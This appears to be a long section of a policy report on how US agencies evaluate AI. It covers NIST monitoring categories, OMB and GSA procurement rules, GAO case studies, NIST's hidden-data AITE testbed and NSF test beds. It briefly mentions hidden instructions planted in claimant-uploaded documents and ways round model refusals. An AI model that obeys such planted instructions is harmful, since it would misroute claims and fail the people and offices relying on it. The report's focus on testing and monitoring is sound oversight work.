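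Sehwag described the aim as finding out how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. DualChem measures that only indirectly, because it tests models, not novices. A correct answer gives a novice uplift only if she can think of the right question, understand the reply and carry it out with real equipment, and could not have found the same thing with a search engine. If a model is wrong one-third of the time, a novice may not be able to tell which answers to trust, whereas an expert could. The same score may therefore mean more uplift for a trained chemist than for a beginner.

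The laboratory trial illustrates the risk of skipping these steps. Hong and colleagues ran it because language models were already doing well on biology benchmarks, yet participants who had the models were no more likely to finish the main procedure than those who didn't. DualChem is still useful, because a model that fails nearly every question is unlikely to help anybody much. Officials can use the benchmark to decide which models they needn't worry about and which justify an expensive trial, and to check within days of a release which group a new model belongs in.

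Officials who use it this way need to know how it counts refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a model that can answer but refuses gets the same low score as one that can't answer. The difference matters once someone finds a way around the refusals.

### What to watch after launch

The office uses the system for years after the trial ends, while the claims, the rules and the software change. In NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring after launch into six kinds. The right-hand column below applies them to the benefits office.

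| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | What the benefits office might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether it still picks the queue that a caseworker would |
| Operational | Does the service run reliably? | Outages, delays and cost per claim |
| Human factors | Does it work well for the people who use it? | Whether caseworkers still open the file behind a summary |
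| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Hidden instructions in documents that claimants upload |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Error rates for different groups of claimants |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society more broadly? | Whether fewer eligible people apply |

AI 800-4 is mainly a report on problems and does not give operators a complete procedure to follow. The gaps Rao and colleagues describe include the difficulty of noticing when performance slowly gets worse, records scattered across many systems, and a lack of trusted guidelines. The scattered records would affect the benefits office quickly. The AI company may hold the model's replies, a contractor the chat software, and the office the final decision on the claim, so nobody can follow one claimant's case from start to finish unless the contracts provide for it.

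A slow decline in accuracy is hard to detect from small weekly samples. If a caseworker in the office re-sorts 50 randomly chosen claims every week and the model's true accuracy is 86 percent, the weekly result will have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so a fall to 80 percent would look like ordinary variation. After four weeks the office has 200 claims and a margin of about 5 points, and the fall starts to become detectable. A busier office could shorten the delay by checking more claims, but this would take more of its caseworkers' time.

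It also matters which claims the office samples. If it checks only those the model marked urgent, it will find the false alarms but miss urgent claims that the model put in the routine queue. Those mistakes leave people waiting for money, and staff can find them only by checking claims that appear to be routine.

Some signals that are easy to collect are ambiguous. For example, the office's software could count how often caseworkers overrule the model. If the rate falls from 12 percent to 3 percent, the model may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its work. The office could find out by adding a few claims with known errors to the normal workload and seeing whether anybody corrects them.

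None of this measures uplift, because once everybody has the system there is no comparison group. A staggered launch provides one. If the agency has 40 branches and can only install the system in 10 a month, it can choose the order by lottery and compare the branches that have it with those still waiting. This costs little more than the launch itself, but the agency has to decide on it beforehand, and managers may object if the lottery puts the most enthusiastic branch last.

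### NIST's own studies of real use

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme goes beyond test scores. It began in 2024, a year before the Action Plan, but NIST now lists it as work that supports the plan. ARIA has three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators check what a system can do. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make it fail, and in field testing, people use it much as they ordinarily would. The three levels can give quite different pictures of the same chatbot, because red-teamers may quickly find faults that never come up in normal use and ignore faults that annoy every ordinary user.

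Field testing makes members of the public research subjects, which brings duties that benchmark testing doesn't. In slides on research ethics at NIST, Andrews (2024) listed a planned study of whether people understand the information sheet that ARIA gives to field testers, to improve consent forms for later NIST research on AI. The slides also compared AI research with the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people who take part in research. A benefits office running a trial on claimants rather than on its own closed files would face the same questions, and claimants who depend on the office for their income may not feel free to refuse.

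The Action Plan's request for productivity measurements in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture had made little progress by March 2026. NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, where it already had contacts. For healthcare, education and finance, it was arranging online discussions with the White House science office about what stops organisations from adopting AI. The discussions were meant to lead to a list of evaluation projects for CAISI. Of the plan's three examples, NIST's account of this work included only healthcare, where the agency was still collecting experiences rather than measuring productivity.

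Measuring uplift is difficult partly because the data is hard to get. A hospital or factory may not want to give a government agency its records of how long jobs take, and an AI company may not want to hand over its models. NIST is working with OpenMined, an organisation whose software lets outsiders analyse data without receiving a copy. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary guidance on measuring "workforce or productivity uplift" and other effects. Even with good software, an analyst who has records only of people who chose to use AI would struggle to separate the tool's effect from differences between those people and people who didn't. To avoid this, the hospital would have to agree to assign the tool at random before the data is collected.

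## How agencies test AI before they buy and use it

Nearly four months before the Action Plan came out, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, ordered federal agencies to test some of their AI. On 3 April 2025 it sent them two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.

### What the budget office requires

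The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives OMB's definition as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as a person's civil rights or safety. Under OMB memo M-25-21, an agency must test such a system before launch, write an impact assessment and monitor the system in use. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

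A model that decided who gets benefits would clearly count. The claims-sorting model is less clear. A manager could argue that the queue only sets the order in which caseworkers read claims, but someone whose urgent claim sits in the routine queue for three weeks goes without money while they wait. The case summaries are even harder to classify. On paper, a summary is not the principal basis for a decision, because a caseworker makes the decision. If caseworkers stop opening the files, the summary becomes the principal basis in practice, and the office may never revisit its original classification.

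OMB's rules on buying AI are less strict. M-25-22 directs agencies to bring together staff with technical, legal, privacy and civil rights expertise, and to write contract terms on data and intellectual property. According to GAO's table of the memo's provisions, the memo only encourages agencies to test a product before signing the contract. The benefits office could therefore test a product only after paying for it, when it has less room to bargain.

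OMB says an agency that runs its own evaluation should choose the test data itself, keep it away from the vendor, and make it as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. The office's 500 closed claims would meet all three conditions.

OMB gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to bring their policies into line with M-25-22, and a year, until early April 2026, to put the high-impact practices in place. GAO offers only partial evidence on whether agencies met the first deadline. It reviewed the policies in force in September 2025 at GSA (the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government) and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. In April 2026, more than three months after the deadline, it recommended that all four start collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed, so their December updates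 had probably missed at least that point. GAO did not audit whether agencies met the second deadline, which fell ten days before it published.

### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

GSA launched USAi in 2025 as a shared platform where agency staff can try and compare generative AI models from several companies. It was free at first, but GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reported that GSA planned to start charging for it. GSA officials told GAO that they preferred to pay the AI companies by use instead of buying licences, because they didn't expect most employees to use the system much.

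GSA was already testing leading models itself. Its staff repeat a set of performance tests over time, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. Suppose a new version sorts 88 percent of claims correctly, up from 86 percent, and the price rises from two cents a claim to six. On 100,000 claims, the benefits office would pay $4,000 more and get 2,000 more claims into the right queue, at $2 each. That is probably cheaper than a clerk's time if the improvement is real, but a two-point difference on 500 test claims may be due to chance.

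On 18 March 2026, GSA and CAISI announced a memorandum of understanding to improve this testing. According to GSA, CAISI will provide tools and guidance for evaluating advanced models, help GSA choose benchmarks and interpret the scores, and support hands-on testing in real federal workflows. GSA supplies the platform and its users. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the tests will cover performance, security and functionality.

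The two agencies also promised materials for everyone else:

- evaluation guidelines and checklists that agencies can use to assess AI tools for their own missions;
- guidelines on method for assessments before deployment;
- tools for measuring how a system performs after deployment.

Neither announcement gave a date for any of the materials. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan up to 27 August, credits GSA with USAi and other purchasing tools but mentions no checklist or guideline from the agreement. The audit covers 103 recommendations in a few pages, so it could have missed a short document. The materials are best described as announced, with their release unconfirmed.

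Even less is known about the tests. In March, a GSA spokesman did not respond when a reporter asked how the agency evaluated models at the time, what its scoring rubric would look like and whether it would publish the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Without the rubric, another agency cannot tell whether a high score on GSA's tests is relevant to its own work.

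A benefits office could still use USAi to try its instructions for sorting claims on several models and drop the models that obviously struggle. It would then need to run its own test on closed claims, because GSA offers the platform mainly for chat and administrative support. The promised checklists may therefore help the office more than GSA's scores. A good checklist would remind staff to have two caseworkers check the answer key and to report a margin of error. NIST gives similar advice in more detail in its draft guide to benchmark testing.

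### A contract that gives the government a right to test

A vendor's usual terms may not let a customer run thousands of automated test questions through its product. In March 2026 GSA published a draft clause for its own contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would let the government run its own benchmarks on a vendor's system at any time. The vendor would have to supply the interfaces needed to run them. The tests would run on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", while a vendor's advertised score may come from a different version or setting.

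Under the draft, vendors would also have to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before replacing a major version, and 15 days before replacing a minor one. The benefits office could use that time to run its 500 claims through both models.

GSA listed the subjects of these tests as "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The item on ideological content comes from a July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In its March draft, GSA named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that a vendor's system must not favour.

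Nobody has said how to measure unsolicited ideological content. An evaluator would probably write questions that don't invite an opinion and have people mark the replies that volunteer one. If a claimant asks whether child support counts as income and the chatbot adds a paragraph on whether the income limits are fair, most markers would flag it. If it instead adds that a same-sex spouse counts as part of the household, one marker might see ideology and another a correct statement of the rules. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks also set out to measure concepts with no agreed meaning.

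GSA could reduce the problem by publishing its marking instructions and how often its markers agree. The March draft allowed GSA to keep its questions, data and methods secret. Keeping the questions secret makes sense because a vendor could train on them. A vendor who knew only the marking rules would gain much less of an unfair advantage and could at least dispute a bad result.

Many companies that sell AI to the government build on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose how it works. A small firm that sells the benefits office a claims sorter could reword its instructions to the underlying model, but it could not retrain the model. The law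 firm Alston & Bird lists the lack of objective standards for neutrality among industry's complaints about the clause's first draft. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

Civil-liberties groups worried more about how officials might use the clause. Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she doesn't know what unsolicited ideological content means. She fears that an agency could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. I find this the more serious objection, because a contractor can budget for a test it understands but can't protect itself against one whose meaning depends on the official running it.

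GSA rewrote the clause twice. The June column below draws mainly on Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The September column draws mainly on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
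| Which contracts | Any purchase of AI capabilities | Any contract under which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| Neutrality | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | Same rule without the example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
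| Suspending the system | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The September text keeps the government's right to run automated assessments, including for unsolicited ideological content. Vendors must still describe, on request, how they test for "unbiased AI principles", although GSA deleted the list of those principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the civil-liberties group CDT told Will that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but the shorter text leaves less room to do so.

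GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, a change an agency makes to its own buying rules for a whole category of contracts. It took effect on 19 October and applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its Schedule contracts, the catalogue from which agencies order at negotiated prices, in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, although Mondaq's title calls the clause a "final rule".

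Two less prominent provisions may help the benefits office more than the right to test. Contractors may not train models on government data without express permission. Test questions count as government data once the office submits them, so it could reuse its 500 claims next year with less concern that the model had trained on them. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. That would be a good time to rerun the test, though the office would depend on the contractor to detect the change.

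If the government cancels an order because the vendor broke the contract, the clause may also require the vendor to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the order's value. On a $2 million order, the cap would be $500,000.

But the clause covers only language models. An agency that buys software for reading X-rays or aerial photographs would have to negotiate its own right to test. The clause also exempts products in which the language model is incidental. Vendors can add such features without being asked, as one did when GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot.

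### What GAO found

GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. It chose the cases for variety, so they don't represent the whole government, but they are the best public evidence of how agencies buy AI in practice.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a system called Automated Decision Support to help assess veterans' benefits claims. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had struggled to set criteria for comparing bids because they had too few technical experts. They wanted those experts to be involved when VA chose the vendor. An agency that brings in experts only after signing a contract can measure how well the product works, but may find that it has bought the wrong one.

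To meet a deadline, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to order a tool that helps draft disaster plans. Officials said they could not add terms requiring the vendor to test the tool afterwards. FEMA also bought a model that assesses storm damage from aerial images. Its staff found that the model had trouble telling types of home apart, and they expected it to make more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of these problems. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues in another state could have relied on the model without knowing about them. FEMA had retired both systems by February 2026.

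VA's evaluation of a suicide-prevention tool went better because it stopped a bad purchase. The tool, SoKat, searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. VA dropped it in January 2023, before putting it into production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. But the staff wrote down no lessons, so the teams on VA's several other AI purchases for preventing suicide may have to learn the same thing again.

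GAO's main finding from these cases was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge, including sample contract language, through an online repository run by GSA, which was one of the four. Agency officials said they weren't prepared to share it because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect it.

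GAO also found better practice at Maven, a military system that searches satellite and aerial imagery for possible targets. The Maven team awarded small contracts to several vendors and tried out their products before making larger purchases. Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements, and officials learned that this kept them from holding vendors to results. They now write performance measures into new contracts. GSA also tested models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi.

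### Inventories, plans and published results

Agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. GAO used them to find cases to study, but it had to check with officials whether the entries it picked involved a contract, and one recent system it studied was not in any public inventory. The Defense Department's list of more than 200 AI activities is classified. The inventories help auditors decide where to look, but they can't replace testing.

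Compliance plans have a similar limit because they show only what an agency intends to do. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan*, for example, sets out the agency's response to the two OMB memoranda, but a claimant who wants to know whether a system works would need the completed assessment.

CAISI is the clearest example of a federal body that publishes its own evaluations. The Wilson Center lists CAISI reports on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The reports cover the models' abilities and security, and none tests a product for an agency's own work. GAO does not mention a published evaluation for any of the 13 purchases. Some may exist elsewhere, and agencies may have good reasons for withholding others, such as veterans' privacy. But when an agency keeps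 its results internal, other agencies cannot reuse the work and outsiders cannot check it.

### From a NIST guide to an official's decision

NIST's unfinished guide to benchmark testing is voluntary, so an agency that wants to require it has to write it into policy. A contracting officer then has to turn that policy into contract terms and criteria for comparing bids. Someone with the right skills has to run the test, and the manager choosing the product has to see the result before signing.

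Most of the problems in GAO's cases arose after the policy stage. VA lacked the experts to write good criteria, FEMA could not get testing terms into its contract, and staff who learned something useful kept no record of it. Better NIST advice on confidence intervals would not have helped with any of these problems. GSA's clause partly fixes this for language models by putting the right to test into the contract from the start, but it does not require agencies to test or provide the staff to do so.

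The Wilson Center reached a similar conclusion. It found that CAISI has a working evaluation programme but that the public record does not yet show how agencies use the findings in procurement. It suggests that confusion in the AI industry about which benchmarks are relevant may explain the gap. This is probably part of the reason. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. But an agency can test a claims sorter without a universal test if it has a few hundred of its own claims, a reliable answer key and enough time.

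Time may be the hardest of these to find. Senior VA officials told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, and AI developers may replace a model several times in that period. Testing at the start would then evaluate a product the agency never receives. The office would do better to prepare its test questions early, then run them just before it signs and again after each major update. OMB could make this routine by requiring a recent test result in the file before a contracting officer signs for any high-impact system.

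## Testbeds: hidden test data at NIST and field trials funded by NSF and DOE

A benefits office that has written its own test could let another organisation run it. In July 2026 NIST launched a service that does this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations give NIST private test data, developers give it models, and NIST publishes the scores. NIST calls AITE a "sequestered testbed environment" because a neutral party holds the test data and developers never receive it.

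In the Action Plan, the White House used "testbeds" to mean farms, roads and clinics where researchers could pilot AI with NSF and DOE money, rather than hidden test data. With hidden data, an evaluator can measure how often a model recognises a diseased leaf in a photograph it wasn't trained on. In a farm pilot, the evaluator can also find out whether the grower notices the warning, believes it and treats the right row in time.

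NIST did not mention the Action Plan in AITE's launch bulletin or road map. AITE fits the plan's recommendation on the science of measurement better than the one on testbeds.

### How AITE works

In the road map for AITE, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant, data providers and model providers. A test goes through four steps:

1. A data provider submits a dataset that others cannot get at, and a task to perform on it. The benefits office could submit its 500 closed claims, with the names removed, and ask models to choose a queue for each.
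2. A model provider submits a model. NIST accepts any model that works with its API, the interface through which its software sends questions and collects answers. It tests models in the order in which they arrive.
3. NIST runs the model on the hidden data and compares the replies with the answer key. It treats both the data and the model as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is not secret but needs protection.
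4. NIST posts the result on a public leaderboard, with the name of the model, the organisation that submitted it, the score and a measure of uncertainty.

In return, data providers get measurements of "top models" on their own data without having to run an evaluation. This is attractive to an office with no testing staff, but NIST can deliver it only if the companies with the top models take part. Participation is voluntary and NIST publishes the results of every submission, so a company that expects a poor score has a reason not to participate.

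The office would probably have to wait, because in the early phases NIST will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much difference they would make. Its first three tests all use images, and language tests are still to come. The road map lists security good enough for controlled unclassified data as an eventual aim of the programme, but NIST promises current participants that protection in the FAQ of its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. An office whose claims contain medical details would need NIST to clarify this before it sent any data.

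NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the first, it will accept a "very limited" number of further tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. In the second, it will add a few more, mainly to widen the range of tasks and scoring methods. It will accept large numbers only in the third, and in the fourth it will keep expanding with no fixed endpoint. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated system. It has set no dates for the phases because the timing depends on its own capacity and on how many organisations take part.

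NIST has used this method before. In a 2019 evaluation of software that spots activities in video, developers could submit programs for NIST to run on hidden data using its own hardware, according to NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan*. NIST's face recognition tests are much busier than AITE. The October and November 2026 updates alone included 38 new or revised algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

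### The first three tests

AITE started with three tests and results for one model, an open-source system released in autumn 2025 that NIST identifies only as "Example Model 1." The scores below are from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Test | What the model sees | What it must answer | Size | Example model's score |
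|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Part of a diagram of a quantum dot's electrical response | The probability of no dot, one dot or two | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome variant curation | A picture of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed variants | Whether the whole list is correct | 10,000 images | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Public safety event recognition | Three frames from a video | Whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 sets | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

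The evaluation period began in August. The results page still listed only the example model in mid-August, and it is unconfirmed whether NIST had published scores for any outside model by December.

**Quantum dots** are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and researchers who work with them spend a lot of time adjusting voltages by trial and error. In its specification, NIST (2026) scores a model by mean squared error. If the correct answer is one dot and a model gives probabilities of 0.2 for no dot, 0.7 for one and 0.1 for two, its errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.14, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.05.

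The example model's score of 0.27 is worse than the 0.22 or less that a program would get by giving each answer a probability of one-third without using the picture. The model may still be able to read the diagrams but have far too much confidence in its answers. If the answer key is definite, a model that always puts its full confidence on one answer scores 0 when it is right and 0.67 when it is wrong. It would score 0.27 by being right about 60 percent of the time, which is well above chance.

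**Genome variants.** A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a faulty list and how often it rejects a correct one. Tossing a coin or always giving the same answer scores 0.5. The example model scored 0.56, which is worse, and over 10,000 images, chance is not a plausible explanation. Something systematic went wrong, perhaps in how the model processed the images or interpreted the question, but NIST published no explanation with the score.

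The third score, for public safety, is the hardest to interpret. In the specification, NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a missed event and assumes that an event is under way only 1 percent of the time. Together these give the false-alarm rate 1,980 times the weight of the miss rate. NIST scales the final formula so that a model that never raises the alarm scores 1. A single false alarm in 3,000 sets would add at least 0.66 to a model's score.

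On that scale, the example model's 0.0688 means that it raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of events, which would be excellent. The specification also defines a raw cost before scaling. If the published figure is the raw cost, the model raised a false alarm about once in 300 sets and did worse than a model that never raised the alarm, which would have a cost of 0.01. The label on the results page, "Detection Cost Function Value", fits both readings, so a fire chief could not tell from the leaderboard whether the model is very good or worse than one that never raises the alarm.

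The weights are also a matter of judgment. NIST penalises false alarms because a dispatcher has to review the images each time. That makes sense for a control room with thousands of cameras, where staff would soon ignore a system that kept raising false alarms. A town that wants early warning of fires might prefer nearly the opposite weights, which could change how the models rank.

### What hidden data fixes and what it leaves

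AITE deals well with contamination because the benefits office's claims were never on the public web. The answers to SWE-bench were, so models could reproduce them. Scale AI kept its DualChem questions private to avoid the same problem. Its head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill.

This protection can weaken with repeated submissions. A developer who submits twenty versions of a model gets twenty scores and can keep whichever changes raised them, so the model slowly adapts to questions that nobody at the company has seen. Paravision is on its 23rd submission to NIST's face recognition tests, but repetition doesn't seem to decide the ranking there. The first algorithm TrueSight Laboratories ever submitted shared the lead on three of the four image sets that Biometric Update compared.

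Hidden test data also has to stay at NIST. If a company offers its model only over the internet, NIST has to send every test image to the company's computers, where it could end up in the training data. NIST does not explain in the road map how it will test these models, which include many of the strongest.

Keeping a test secret does not make it more valid. The public safety videos are scripted and mostly filmed at a distance. When there is an event, the three frames show its beginning, middle and end, so someone has already located it, whereas a city's camera system would have to find it in hours of footage. For the genome test, NIST (2026) deliberately chose difficult regions, which makes the test more informative about hard cases, but the score doesn't apply to the whole genome. NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

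Face recognition gives an idea of how large such differences can be. No algorithm led on all four image sets that Biometric Update compared, which include police booking photographs and pictures taken at border kiosks. A border agency that chose software based on the booking photograph results could easily pick the wrong product.

Elicitation is another gap, because every model in the quantum dot and public safety tests gets the same fixed prompt, and a developer whose model does badly with it can't see the questions to find out why.

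The margins of error, which NIST calculates by bootstrapping, may also be too small. The 641 quantum dot images are patches of larger diagrams. If several come from the same diagram, they are not independent, just as DROP's questions about a shared passage are not, and the margin of error is too small unless NIST resamples whole diagrams. The same applies to frames from one video.

Outsiders can't check a hidden answer key, and in FrontierMath's case the expert checkers missed many errors. NIST has been open about how it checked its own keys, and its methods vary a good deal. Four experts independently inspected every quantum dot diagram. For the genome data, NIST relied on a previously validated method and had an expert check some items. For the videos, it reports only that people watched and labelled them, not how often they agreed.

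Participants therefore have to trust NIST, which is a better host than most companies because it has no AI model to sell. Its Information Technology Laboratory runs AITE, so reports that CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House don't directly concern the laboratory. But a developer still has to hand over a model that may have been very expensive to train, and a hospital has to hand over its records.

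### Tests in which neither side hands over its property

CAISI is looking for a way around this. In March 2026 it signed a CRADA with the non-profit OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous measurement even when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential for reasons such as trade secrets, data protection or national security.

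OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets outside researchers analyze data that stays on its owner's computers. Usually, a researcher writes the code for an analysis, often using made-up data with the same layout. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data, and sends back only the result. The check is necessary because a researcher who requested the average of a single patient's record would learn about that patient.

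Testing an AI model is harder because both the test data and the model must stay secret. If a hospital sends its records to the AI company, the company can read them, and if the company sends its model to the hospital, the hospital could copy it. One solution is to run the test on a third computer whose processor has a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't look into. Both sides inspect the test program in advance, send the records and the model in encrypted form, and receive only the score. Another solution is to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, which is much slower and so far impractical for the largest models. NIST named only PySyft "and subsequent advances" as the software for the project, so it is not clear which approach CAISI will take.

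If it works, the benefits office could test a vendor's closed model on complete claims, including the medical details that often decide which queue a claim belongs in, but AITE can't offer that yet.

However, sealed testing would make one common kind of mistake harder to catch. Staff at the National Fair Housing Alliance caught such a mistake by reading raw replies, which a sealed test hides from the evaluator. The two sides could debug the test on invented cases first or agree to release a small sample of replies, but both options take extra work and negotiation.

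The agreement covers research, and CAISI does not seem to have published results from it, whereas AITE has an operating service and a first set of scores.

### NSF's AI-ready test beds

The programme closest to what the White House asked for predates the Action Plan. In the summer of 2024, NSF invited universities to apply for planning grants to make existing test beds "AI-ready", in line with the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The announcement included the phrase "secure, real-world settings" a year before it appeared in the plan.

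NSF offered the grants because, according to its call for proposals, reprinted in NJIT's *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*, developers too often deploy AI systems before anyone fully understands their effects on users, and evaluations often use too few samples to support conclusions beyond a few uses. Applicants were to extend an existing test bed and use it to study how AI affects people. The grants would prepare them to submit full proposals later, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Launches Planning Grants for AI Test Platforms; Sethuraman Panchanathan Quoted*.

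In August 2025, a few weeks after the plan came out, NSF announced more than $2 million in planning grants and described them as implementing the plan. The application deadline had been the previous November, so the applicants had written their proposals for the older call. NSF described four of the projects:

| Led by | Setting | What researchers would do there |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Mcity, a site for testing automated vehicles | Test driving software from start to finish of a journey, including encounters with people |
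| Cornell University | The university's agricultural test bed | Develop and try out AI for growing crops with less water and fertiliser |
| Rutgers University | A wireless network in West Harlem, New York | Use AI to run the network better, and adapt the network to serve AI systems |
| University of Maryland, Baltimore County | Disaster response | Use AI, robots and sensors to respond faster to fires, storms and earthquakes |

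Michigan's project is the clearest case of evaluating AI, because it tests driving software. Cornell's combines evaluation with development. The other two mostly use AI to improve something else, although the Maryland project's full name includes "auditing" and "evaluation".

In a field trial of a model that decides when to water a crop, researchers could divide a field into 40 plots, let the model control watering on 20 chosen at random, and leave the rest to the farm's usual practice. At harvest they would compare yield and water use. The results would reflect the effects of broken sensors, a dry August and a farm manager who overrules the model, none of which appear in a set of test images. But most crops are harvested once a year, and by the second harvest the developer may have replaced the model.

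None of this had started when NSF announced the grants, because they pay for planning. The Wilson Center's August 2026 audit listed the same four fields among NSF's funded test beds and mentioned no later round of larger awards. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's investment in AI at over $700 million a year, and the planning grants come to about 0.3 percent of that.

### Programmable cloud laboratories

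NSF has put far more money into a network of programmable cloud laboratories, which also has "test bed" in its name, than into planning grants for AI-ready test beds. The planning grants would cover the network for a little over a week. NSF awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams for the network, an average of $19 million each, and the Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is adding upwards of $20 million.

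In a programmable cloud laboratory, a scientist writes an experiment as a set of instructions and sends it over the internet, and machines carry it out. The first sites cover fields from biotechnology and chemistry to metals and electronics. An AI model can suggest an experiment and use the result to suggest the next one. NSF wants people to work alongside the automated systems at every step.

These laboratories mainly use AI for research. NSF correctly says that they implement a priority of the Action Plan, but that priority falls under "Invest in AI-Enabled Science", where the White House asked NSF, DOE, NIST and others to invest in automated cloud-enabled labs. Counting the $380 million towards the evaluation testbeds as well would make the testbeds look much better funded than they are.

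The laboratories could still become useful for evaluation. If a model predicts that a new alloy will be stronger than steel, the machines can make and measure it. Because the answer doesn't exist until the experiment is over, this would avoid contamination without any secrecy, at least in fields where an experiment takes days. NSF included testing and evaluating among the network's purposes when it first advertised the funding, then up to $100 million. The announcement of the awards only briefly mentions what the experiments might teach researchers about AI systems.

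### The Genesis Mission and the Energy Department

The cloud laboratories are also NSF's main contribution to the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI for scientific discovery. Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 and put DOE in charge. One of the mission's challenges is to build laboratories that AI can run by itself. Several of NSF's 20 teams include DOE national laboratories.

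Other agencies have since joined the mission or described their work as part of it. In July 2026 NSF presented $83 million in awards as support for the mission. The awards are for systems that will help researchers find, store and share scientific data, and include no testing of AI products. On 4 August NIST (2026) announced that it was joining with two efforts, run through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. These are closer to the plan's idea of a testbed, because a factory or a water utility is a real setting. The design of the projects will determine whether NIST measures how well AI works there or mainly helps companies to adopt it.

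DOE's delivery of its share of the testbed item is the hardest to establish and remains unconfirmed. The AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory lets researchers try out new kinds of AI chip, but it tests hardware and started well before the plan. In a short audit, the Wilson Center credits DOE with choosing federal sites for data centres and funding work on the electricity grid, but mentions no DOE testbed for farming, transport or healthcare. Because the audit is short, a small programme could be missing from it.

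### "Secure, real-world settings"

The two halves of the White House's phrase are hard to satisfy together. At a closed vehicle-testing site, researchers can repeatedly stage a child running into the road without endangering anyone, but they know the child is coming, and real streets contain things nobody thought to stage. Unplanned events do happen on a working farm or a Harlem street, but researchers have less control there, and a fault can ruin a crop or cut off somebody's phone.

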